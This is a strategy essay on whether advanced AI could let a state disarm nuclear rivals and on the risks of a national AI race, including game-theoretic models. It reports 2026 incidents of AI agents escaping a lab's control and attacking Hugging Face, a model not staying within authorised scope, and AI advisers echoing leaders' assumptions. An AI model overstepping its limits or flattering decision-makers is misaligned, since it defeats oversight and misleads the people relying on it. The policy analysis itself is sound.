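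Supporters of damage limitation reply that a war might start whatever the theorists recommend, and that saving millions of people would then be worth a great deal. They also think damage limitation makes threats more believable. An American promise to fight for an ally is easier to believe if the United States would lose fewer cities by keeping it, and a rival that believes the promise might be less likely to attack the ally.

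Winter-Levy regards how much damage a country would accept as a political question rather than a technical one, and past answers have varied enormously. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, planned for a second strike that could kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He wanted a threat large enough to leave no doubt, so his figure doesn't show that a smaller threat would have failed. But an analyst who treated that figure as the minimum needed for deterrence could conclude that a rival was disarmed when it still had dozens of warheads.

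Damage limitation becomes more tempting when a leader expects to be attacked. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if it absorbed a full attack, but only 20 if it struck first. A leader who counted only his own country's losses would expect to lose less by striking if he put the chance of an enemy attack above 20%. In a quiet year the chance would be far lower, but a frightened adviser might put it that high in a crisis over Taiwan. The rival's leaders could make the same calculation, which would give them a reason to fire first.

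### What a successful strike would cost the attacker

Even a strike that destroyed every enemy weapon could harm the attacker through fallout and changes to the climate. Cold War planners expected fallout from a counterforce attack to kill tens of millions of people in the target country. Pimpale argues that weapons accurate to within a few metres could carry much smaller warheads, which would cut deaths to tens of thousands. He considers that number "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start".

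His estimate depends on the attacker knowing exactly where each target is, which is reasonable for silos but much less so for mobile launchers. Winter-Levy noted that in most unclassified studies, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. This takes larger warheads or more of them, so an attacker with imperfect sensors would have to choose between missing launchers and killing many more people.

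Fallout also crosses borders. Prevailing winds blow from China towards South Korea and Japan, both American allies. In October 1976, rain brought down fallout from a Chinese nuclear test on the eastern United States about a week after the explosion. The amounts were small, but they came from a single bomb, and a disarming strike could involve hundreds.

The climatic effects are harder to estimate. If cities burn fiercely enough, soot can rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine* (2022), Lili Xia and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. They estimated that about 255 million people could starve within two years. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a similar war and found that too little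 soot would rise high enough to cause serious cooling. The two groups disagree mainly about how much fuel a city contains and how intensely it burns.

A counterforce strike would probably start fewer fires than either group assumed for its bombs, because many silos are in deserts or farmland. But submarine bases, airfields and command posts are often close to towns. A leader could not rule out losing part of his own country's harvest, even if he won the war.

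### Whether a leader would believe the odds

Nikita Lalwani asked 80,000 Hours to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had found every weapon and identified every decoy, including ones no American had heard of. He would then have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief, without having tested the strike.

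How sure a leader would need to be depends on what he stands to gain and lose. If he thinks failure would be 100 times as bad as success would be good, he needs more than a 99% chance of success. Engineers would need about 300 trials without a failure to show, with the usual 95% statistical confidence, that a machine works at least 99% of the time, and an attacker can't hold even one full trial of a disarming strike.

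Lalwani's argument is weaker for some parts of the strike, such as tracking submarines. An attacker could test its tracking system every day by sending an attack submarine to check a reported position, or by predicting when each boat would return to port. After a year of correct predictions, a president might reasonably trust the system to find submarines. But he would have no comparable evidence that all the attacks would succeed within the same few minutes, or that the rival had no countermeasure in reserve for wartime.

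Winter-Levy thinks leaders would also be cautious because they know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas losing an AI race is a vague danger that might turn out to be tolerable. But not all leaders would weigh the risk the same way. In the discussion below the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a reader suggested that AI could make a state less afraid of retaliation, because the AI's owners could restore it from backups after a war. The author replied that a democracy would want near-certainty before striking, but an authoritarian government might accept less certainty. He also worried that leaders might care less about their citizens' safety once machines did most of the work.

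A recent incident gives some reason to doubt that governments will be sceptical of AI. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report wrongly said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives the details. An analyst had given a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's cargo list. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write the report. Troops were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and discovered the error.

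Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, a commentary for The Intercept, goes well beyond the evidence in treating this as a case in which AI could have led to human extinction. CNN's account came from four unnamed people, one of whom said the report "almost started a war", and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but a nuclear war would have required many further decisions. Governments also made such mistakes before chatbots. In 1993 the United States wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and the dispute ended without fighting.

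The 2026 episode is still useful evidence about trust, because the false claim circulated as a finished intelligence report. Officials learned that a chatbot had helped produce it only after the operation was under way. A president might likewise be told that American intelligence had located China's forces, instead of hearing the sentence in Lalwani's example, and never learn how much of that conclusion came from AI. People did catch the error in time in 2026, but a disarming strike would leave less time to reconsider, because the locations would go out of date during any delay.

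President Trump has reportedly asked a chatbot for advice before a military operation. In an October letter, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cited a TIME report that he spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, including about how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok predicted that many would celebrate, and American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. International Business Times UK's *Democrats Demand Trump's Grok Chats* notes that the prediction seemed to come true, but that the reporting doesn't establish that Grok influenced the decision. Venezuela has no nuclear weapons, so a wrong answer would have been far less dangerous than one about a strike on a nuclear-armed rival. But a leader who has seen AI give good advice on several smaller questions might then trust it on a much larger one that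 nobody can check.

AI may also tell leaders what they want to hear. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that it could return their own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". The commentary that HeadTopics summarises uses the example of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden. President Obama's advisers disagreed beforehand about whether bin Laden was in the compound. An AI might have combined their views into a probability of 63.7%, which would have looked precise but hidden what they disagreed about. A single probability that a disarming strike would succeed would hide much more disagreement.

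### The American monopoly, 1945–49

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so it could have attacked the Soviet Union without fear of nuclear retaliation. This advantage was smaller than it sounds, though people often cite the period as proof that leaders won't use such an advantage.

The United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that none was assembled, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers able to carry the bombs, all at one base in New Mexico. The planes would have needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

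By 1949 the stockpile had grown to about 170 bombs. That May a military committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attacks would kill about 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but would not by themselves force a surrender. It also judged that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

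Some prominent people did propose using the monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. President Truman rejected the idea in a broadcast a week later, calling such wars the weapon of dictators.

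NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in April 1950, argued against a surprise attack on the Soviet Union because it would probably not force a surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders also did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor, and doubted the public would tolerate such an attack.

Truman had both practical and moral or political reasons not to strike, so the case can't show what he would have done if a strike had been sure to work. A successful AI project might remove the practical objections and leave only the moral and political ones. The American nuclear monopoly is therefore fairly weak evidence that a leader with overwhelming superiority would hold back.

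The Berlin crisis of 1961 is closer to the situation that strategists now imagine. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons by then but only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, and White House aides studied a surprise attack to destroy them. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Kennedy that some Soviet long-range weapons would probably survive an American first strike. Kennedy did not attack, but the crisis eased without a war, so he never had to choose between a strike and a serious defeat.

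### Winning without a strike

Pimpale thinks a state that showed it could disarm a rival would have enormous leverage even if it never fired, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. For example, a rival that threatened to use nuclear weapons over Taiwan would know that the threat might provoke a disarming strike.

To make the threat convincing, however, the attacker would have to reveal some of what it could do. If it told China where all the Chinese submarines were, China would move them and try to learn how they had been found. Without any such evidence, China might think the attacker was bluffing. A rival that believed the threat might fire its weapons before it lost them, and it would hesitate to surrender them because it would then have nothing to protect it from the next demand.

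Two studies from 2013 reached different conclusions about how much leverage nuclear weapons give. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, by Matthew Kroenig, examined 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 threats meant to make another state give something up, and found that nuclear powers were no more successful than other states. The findings are partly compatible, since the first study is about having more weapons than an opponent and the second is about having any at all. Neither study includes a state that could reliably disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, so they can't settle how well a threat from such a state would work.

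The American monopoly again offers a partial test. In June 1948, while only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States flew bombers to Britain as a warning, although none could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had shown that the city could survive it.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the leading state could instead make a series of small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. It might build overwhelming conventional forces around Taiwan while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war would end in humiliation. Deniable attacks on China's industry and military research could widen the gap. The essay says nobody can know in advance which demand a rival will refuse. If each demand had a 3% chance of causing nuclear escalation, the chance of at least one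 escalation over 20 demands would be 46%. The risk might also grow with each demand, as the rival's leaders began to fear for their own survival.

Persuasion might lower that risk if AI became far better than people at changing minds. The essay predicts that such AI would work well against an unaided person but less well against a leader whose own AI can check the arguments. Yarhi-Milo's warning suggests that a leader whose AI always agreed with him would be hard for a foreign government to manipulate, but also hard for his own advisers to correct if he wrongly decided that the other side was bluffing.

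The slowest method is to outgrow the rival. The essay points out that the United States never defeated the Soviet Union in battle, and that the cost of the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse. But the collapse did not disarm Moscow, since Russia inherited most of the Soviet arsenal and still has the world's largest nuclear arsenal.

A larger economic lead would not necessarily give more control either. If AI made the American economy grow by 20% a year while Russia's grew by 3%, the gap between them would widen from 15-fold today to a thousandfold in about 27 years. North Korea already faces a gap that large with the United States and has kept its nuclear weapons.

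North Korea's record suggests that even a small nuclear power is hard to coerce. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and five more by 2017, despite sanctions, American threats and pressure from China, which supplies much of its fuel and food. Summits with President Trump in 2018 and 2019 did not persuade it to disarm. But its nuclear weapons are only part of the reason. North Korea had enough artillery within range of Seoul to deter an attack long before its first test, and China does not want its neighbour to collapse.

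Sanctions haven't made Russia withdraw from Ukraine, and fear of escalation kept NATO from sending troops to fight there. But Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Western countries from arming Ukraine, or stop Ukraine from occupying part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Winter-Levy explained such cases as contests of nerves, which the side that cares more about the issue tends to win. If he is right, a state with advanced AI could probably win many disputes that matter only moderately to its rivals. It would have much less success in demanding that they give up their territory, government or nuclear weapons.

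### Which rivals would be easiest to disarm

| Target | Weaknesses | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| China | Six missile submarines; probably stores most warheads apart from their launchers | A strong AI industry; a fast-growing arsenal |
| Russia | Little AI industry of its own | About 704 warheads on submarines; many mobile launchers |
| Britain and France | Four missile submarines each; no land-based missiles | At least one submarine at sea at all times |
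| India and Pakistan | Small arsenals, mostly not deployed | Mobile launchers |
| North Korea | Few missiles that can reach the United States | Tunnels and mobile launchers; Seoul and Tokyo within range |

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks China as the hardest target, then Russia, then the smaller powers. It expects China to survive because China could use its own AI to improve its weapons and factories. Russia has far more warheads but might have to rely on Chinese chips and models to keep up.

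The ranking makes sense for a long competition but not for a sudden attack. Today Russia would be much harder to disarm than China, because it has more submarines, more warheads on them and more weapons ready to fire. China's position should improve as it puts more warheads on its missiles, while Russia's might decline over decades if it fell far behind in AI. Which country is more vulnerable therefore depends on when the attack happens.

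The smaller powers also differ in how hard they would be to disarm. Britain has only 225 warheads, but an attacker would have to find a submarine in the open ocean, and its captain might have orders to retaliate even if the government had been destroyed. For a Chinese project, Britain could be harder to disarm completely than India, which has almost as many warheads but only a small submarine force.

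North Korea is the easiest case for the United States. Suppose it had ten missiles that could reach American cities, and the United States had a 90% chance of destroying each on the ground. If four interceptors then engaged each surviving missile, and each interceptor had a 55% chance of hitting, the chance that no missile got through would be about 96%. This assumes that North Korea uses no decoys and that each failure is independent of the others. Even then, the strike and interceptors would protect only American cities. North Korea has many shorter-range missiles that could reach Seoul or Tokyo, so an American president would be risking his allies' people more than his own.

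Disarming one rival could also start a war with another. American land-based missiles fired at China would pass over Russia, and Russian officers would have only minutes to decide whether their own country was the target. If the United States tried to disarm both countries at once, with a 90% chance of success against each, its chance of disarming both would be 81%.

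## Deciding whether starting the project would make a state safer

A state project could leave its own country worse off even if the state never attempted a disarming strike. It might provoke a war, produce AI that nobody can control, or give a few officials more power than the law can check. A government has to weigh those risks against the risk of holding back while a rival goes ahead.

### The Manhattan Trap

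*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs used to justify a race also make it dangerous. Racing makes sense only if the first state to build superintelligence could overpower every other state, including the nuclear powers, and if governments understand this and put their own survival first. The paper examines what follows if both beliefs are true, without claiming that either is.

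Starting the project could therefore lead to war, because a rival that held these beliefs might attack the project while it still could. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly attacked. They consider three reasons a rival might not attack, and doubt all of them. The rival might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay hidden, but its data centres and power supply would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

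The project gains a state little if spies can steal the AI, because rivals can then keep up. But security good enough to prevent theft gives rivals more reason to use force.

Another consequence is a greater risk of losing control, where people can no longer stop an AI from acting in ways they did not intend. An AI that could overpower Russia or China could also overpower its owner. A decisive lead would most likely come from very rapid progress, which leaves the least time to develop and test controls. Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs make a loss of control more likely and more harmful, but they take no position on how likely it is.

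The remaining danger is unchecked power at home. Whoever controlled the AI would have much the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the police as over foreign armies, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how courts could enforce a ruling against an agency that controlled the AI.

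This danger depends on how many people the AI's owner still needs. Soldiers and technicians can refuse illegal orders, as Leopold Aschenbrenner assumes in his case for government control. But a force able to disarm a nuclear power would probably rely on huge numbers of automated sensors, drones and interceptors, and the more work these machines did, the fewer people could refuse.

The Manhattan Trap shows that racing is risky, but not that it is riskier than holding back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it isn't. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. If racing also carried a 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, however, the total risk of racing would be 23.5%,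 and holding back would be safer:

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 0.235

### Evidence on control from 2026

OpenAI lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September it shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The incidents show that a leading laboratory could not reliably contain the AI it already had. They can't show how hard a superintelligence would be to control, because the systems involved were much weaker. Still, advocates of a state project who assume that control will be solved in time need to explain what would change.

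The second incident is more encouraging, because OpenAI found the problem and held the model back. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains why this matters using a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe as long as the most capable AI they build is within the range they know how to handle. Tests can warn them that they are about to leave that range, but a warning does little good if the developer can't risk stopping. A government that believed it was months from losing a race for survival might find stopping much harder than OpenAI did.

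Racing also gives safety researchers less time to study or use each model before a more capable one replaces it. Even perfect technical control of AI would address only one of the five catastrophic risks that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The others include preventive war and the deliberate misuse of an obedient AI.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. The table gives one state's payoffs in each game.

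| The state | Its rival | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so restraint is better if p is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1. Racing is one point better whatever the value of p, so more trust in the rival would not make restraint the better choice.

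The games differ only in whether a state would rather be the sole owner of superintelligence or live in a world where nobody has it. Katzke and Futerman prefer a world without it because a sole owner would still face the risks of war, loss of control and dictatorship.

A state's leaders may not share that preference. Citizens would suffer most of the harm from a war or an accident, while a leader might value dominance for its own sake. Unchecked power at home endangers citizens but could benefit the person who held it. A population could therefore be in a trust dilemma while its government behaved as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states want security rather than expansion. That is a fair reply to people who defend racing as self-defence, but an assessor cannot infer from it what a particular president or general secretary wants.

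Even people with the same information can value the outcomes differently. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show how the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. They begin with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for both racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower the payoff for both racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not dominate, and raise the payoff for joint restraint to 5 because cooperation has benefits.

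Only the last step makes restraint the better choice against a rival that might race. Before that step, racing does at least as well as restraint whatever the rival does. Their conclusion therefore depends both on races being dangerous and on cooperation bringing real benefits, such as shared safety research and a lower risk of war. They warn that their numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

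### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman argue that restraint could make sense even if inspections were far from perfect. In their example, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (These values assume that their table lists the column player's payoff first in each pair.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

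That figure is very sensitive to how bad it is to be the only one holding back. If the payoff for that outcome in the first trust dilemma were −10 instead of 0, the state would need to be about 92% sure of its rival:

4p − 10(1 − p) > 2p + 1, so p > 11/12

Katzke and Futerman are right that a more dangerous race lowers the trust a state needs before it will hold back, because racing becomes less attractive. But the belief that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power also makes holding back while a rival races much worse, which raises the trust needed. They emphasise the first effect and say little about the second.

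Suppose a state thinks its rival is 40% likely to be complying with an agreement. Inspectors who would catch cheating 60% of the time, and who never raise a false alarm, find nothing. The state's confidence should rise to about 63%:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.625

That is enough in the first version of the game, but not when a state that holds back alone gets −10. To reach 92% from the same starting point, the inspectors would have to catch about 94% of cheating.

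### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a later moment, when two states are already racing and either could deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and the first state wins a prize V. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. In the simplest case, the second state gets no share of the prize. The average results are:

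- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

Both results include the catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose deploying costs I = 1, a catastrophe does D = 100 in damage, the prize is worth V = 5, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is π = 0.9. A state that deploys expects to lose 6.5, and one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 10. It therefore deploys, even though it would be better off if nobody did. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the expected losses would be 96.5 and 100, so deploying would still be better by 3.5. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". With the original damage of 100, it runs from about 1.1 to 12.2.

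Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike. A state that decides not to strike remains at peace and loses nothing, so the strike has to be better than zero. If π is now the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, the prize has to be at least:

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Prize needed, if I = 1 and D = 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | about 12 |
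| 99% | about 2 |

If a strike had even odds of success, the gain from success would have to be slightly larger than the harm from a catastrophe to justify it. In this case, the size of the catastrophe restrains the attacker, but less so as the strike becomes more reliable. A state project that raised the chance of success from 50% to 99% would remove nearly all of this restraint, even if nobody in the government had become more aggressive.

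The formula also sets the risk of waiting to zero. If the state thought there was a 5% chance that its rival would strike first and cause the same damage, the prize needed at 90% would fall from about 12 to about 7. A project that frightened the state's rivals could therefore make them more willing to strike as well.

Tan thinks the AI race lacks this restraint because waiting doesn't make a state safer. If the rival's AI is unsafe, the state that waited suffers the same catastrophe, and if the AI works, the rival dominates.

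The argument assumes that the rival will deploy if the state does not. Suppose instead, in the example with V = 5, that there is only some chance the rival will deploy if the state holds back. Deploying is then better for the state only if that chance is above 65%. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the chance has to be above 96.5%. So a worse catastrophe can restrain both sides, provided each sees a real possibility that the other will wait.

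Tan recognises that his model covers a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In the RAND model, joint restraint is stable if the harm from unsafe AGI outweighs the advantage of building AGI first. That model is the better guide for a government still deciding whether to launch a project. Tan's model describes the position the government might be in a few years after launching one.

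A state's confidence that its own AI is safer than its rival's makes the problem worse. Suppose a state believes that its AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's 80%. With D = 100, its expected loss is 20 if it lets the rival deploy. If it deploys first, its expected loss is 11, even if the AI is worth nothing to it. Both governments could believe that their own AI is the safer one, and each would then see rushing as the responsible choice.

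Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow a race, because it would only persuade both sides that D is larger. OpenAI seems to have contradicted this in 2026, when it paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI also had a reputation and customers to protect, and in Tan's model a loss that falls only on the developer does not cancel out. A secret state project would face fewer losses of that kind. Tan proposes to create them by making developers deposit a large sum that they would forfeit if they deployed AI without a safety certificate. This might work for companies, but no regulator could easily make a government pay.

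### What the winner would gain

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that starting the project would make a state safer, but for a different reason. They argue that winning the race would bring less than advocates expect if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, and great danger if it doesn't.

They describe the first outcome mainly from the loser's side. A United States that lost the race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The winner could fight and win wars in third countries much more easily, so wars might become more common without making nuclear war between the great powers much more likely. This is a serious loss of influence, which some governments would accept large risks to avoid, but it is not the threat to national survival that advocates of racing usually describe.

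In the second outcome, threatened states would take steps to protect their deterrents, and those steps would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib are right that the winner of the race would share this danger. But if deterrence did fail, the state that lost its weapons would be much worse off than the one that kept them. This outcome therefore gives governments a strong reason to prevent a race and, if they cannot, a reason to win it.

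### Whether rivals will race anyway

Advocates of racing reply that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only give it the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that anyone can be certain of this, and argue that one country's project makes the other's more likely. The public evidence fits their view so far, since it does not show a secret Chinese programme to build AGI. They do not say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would build superintelligence regardless.

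The effect on the rival can matter more than the choice between the two games. Suppose the rival is 60% likely to hold back if the state does, but only 20% likely if the state races. In the trust dilemma, restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6:

- Restraint: 3 × 0.6 = 1.8
- Racing: 4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.6

In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint has an advantage only if the rival can see what the state is doing and respond to it, and has not already made up its mind. A project that takes years gives the rival time to notice and respond. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) therefore models the race as a series of interactions between the United States and China rather than one simultaneous choice.

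Advocates also reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that a lead gives developers time to work on safety. Safety researchers may need very capable models, both to study and to help with the research. This is a good reason to want a lead, but it conflicts with the plan to disarm a rival. In the earlier example, the attacker needed a lead of more than 12 months to field its weapons in time. A merged project that was 16 months ahead could spend less than four months on safety before its lead became too short. With today's lead of about seven months, it could not delay at all for safety.

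A government that wanted only to avoid being dominated could use far more of its lead for safety. It would still have to convince its rivals that this was all it wanted, because a lead long enough for a careful pause could also frighten them. Smarter AI may also do little to speed up some of the necessary work, such as passing laws and negotiating with China.

### Alternatives to racing

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares an American national project with three other approaches. "Lock-in" means that a harmful situation, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

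| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Restraint through threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. The researchers also describe a halt as difficult to implement, so its low ratings apply only to a halt that works. The first two rows are the most useful comparison, since private development is close to what the United States has now. A national project would make it easier to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, but on these ratings it would increase the risks of war and lock-in without reducing the risk of losing control.

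RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy avoids the choice between racing and stopping. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. They draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States could do much of this without China's agreement, which makes it easier to start than a treaty. Mazarr would add mutual restraint and reassurance. Neither proposal would stop a company or a state from building AI it could not control, so both address the risk of war much better than the risk of an accident.

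Verified restraint deals with both, but governments would have to agree on what to inspect. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements work best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and it is not yet widespread in the economy and the armed forces.

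AI in general fails both tests. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would pass them, because it would need its own enormous data centres and nobody yet depends on superintelligence. This is doubtful as long as companies use the same data centres to serve customers and train their next models. If useful AI turns into superintelligence gradually, there may be no separate project to ban. An agreement to limit the size of training runs would be easier to define, but negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit as better methods let developers do more with smaller runs.

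A joint project would remove the race by sharing the prize. In Tan's model, with π = 0.9, I = 1 and D = 100, the second state would need about 48% of the prize before competition stopped pushing states to deploy too early. Security is harder to divide than money, since a state that owned the only superintelligence could stop paying whenever it liked, so each member would need access to the AI itself. China would also have to be a member, because a project shared only among democracies would still be racing against it. Even then, a single mistake in the project could affect everyone.

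According to Axios, the White House announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, with the next exchange due by November. AI Frontiers had proposed such talks in April 2025 as a first step towards agreed methods of verification. The incident channel could be useful soon. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese company, Washington could use it to explain quickly that it had not ordered the attack. But neither the channel nor the talks would show Beijing whether the United States had begun a state project. To settle that question, the two governments would have to exchange information about their largest data centres and let each other check it.
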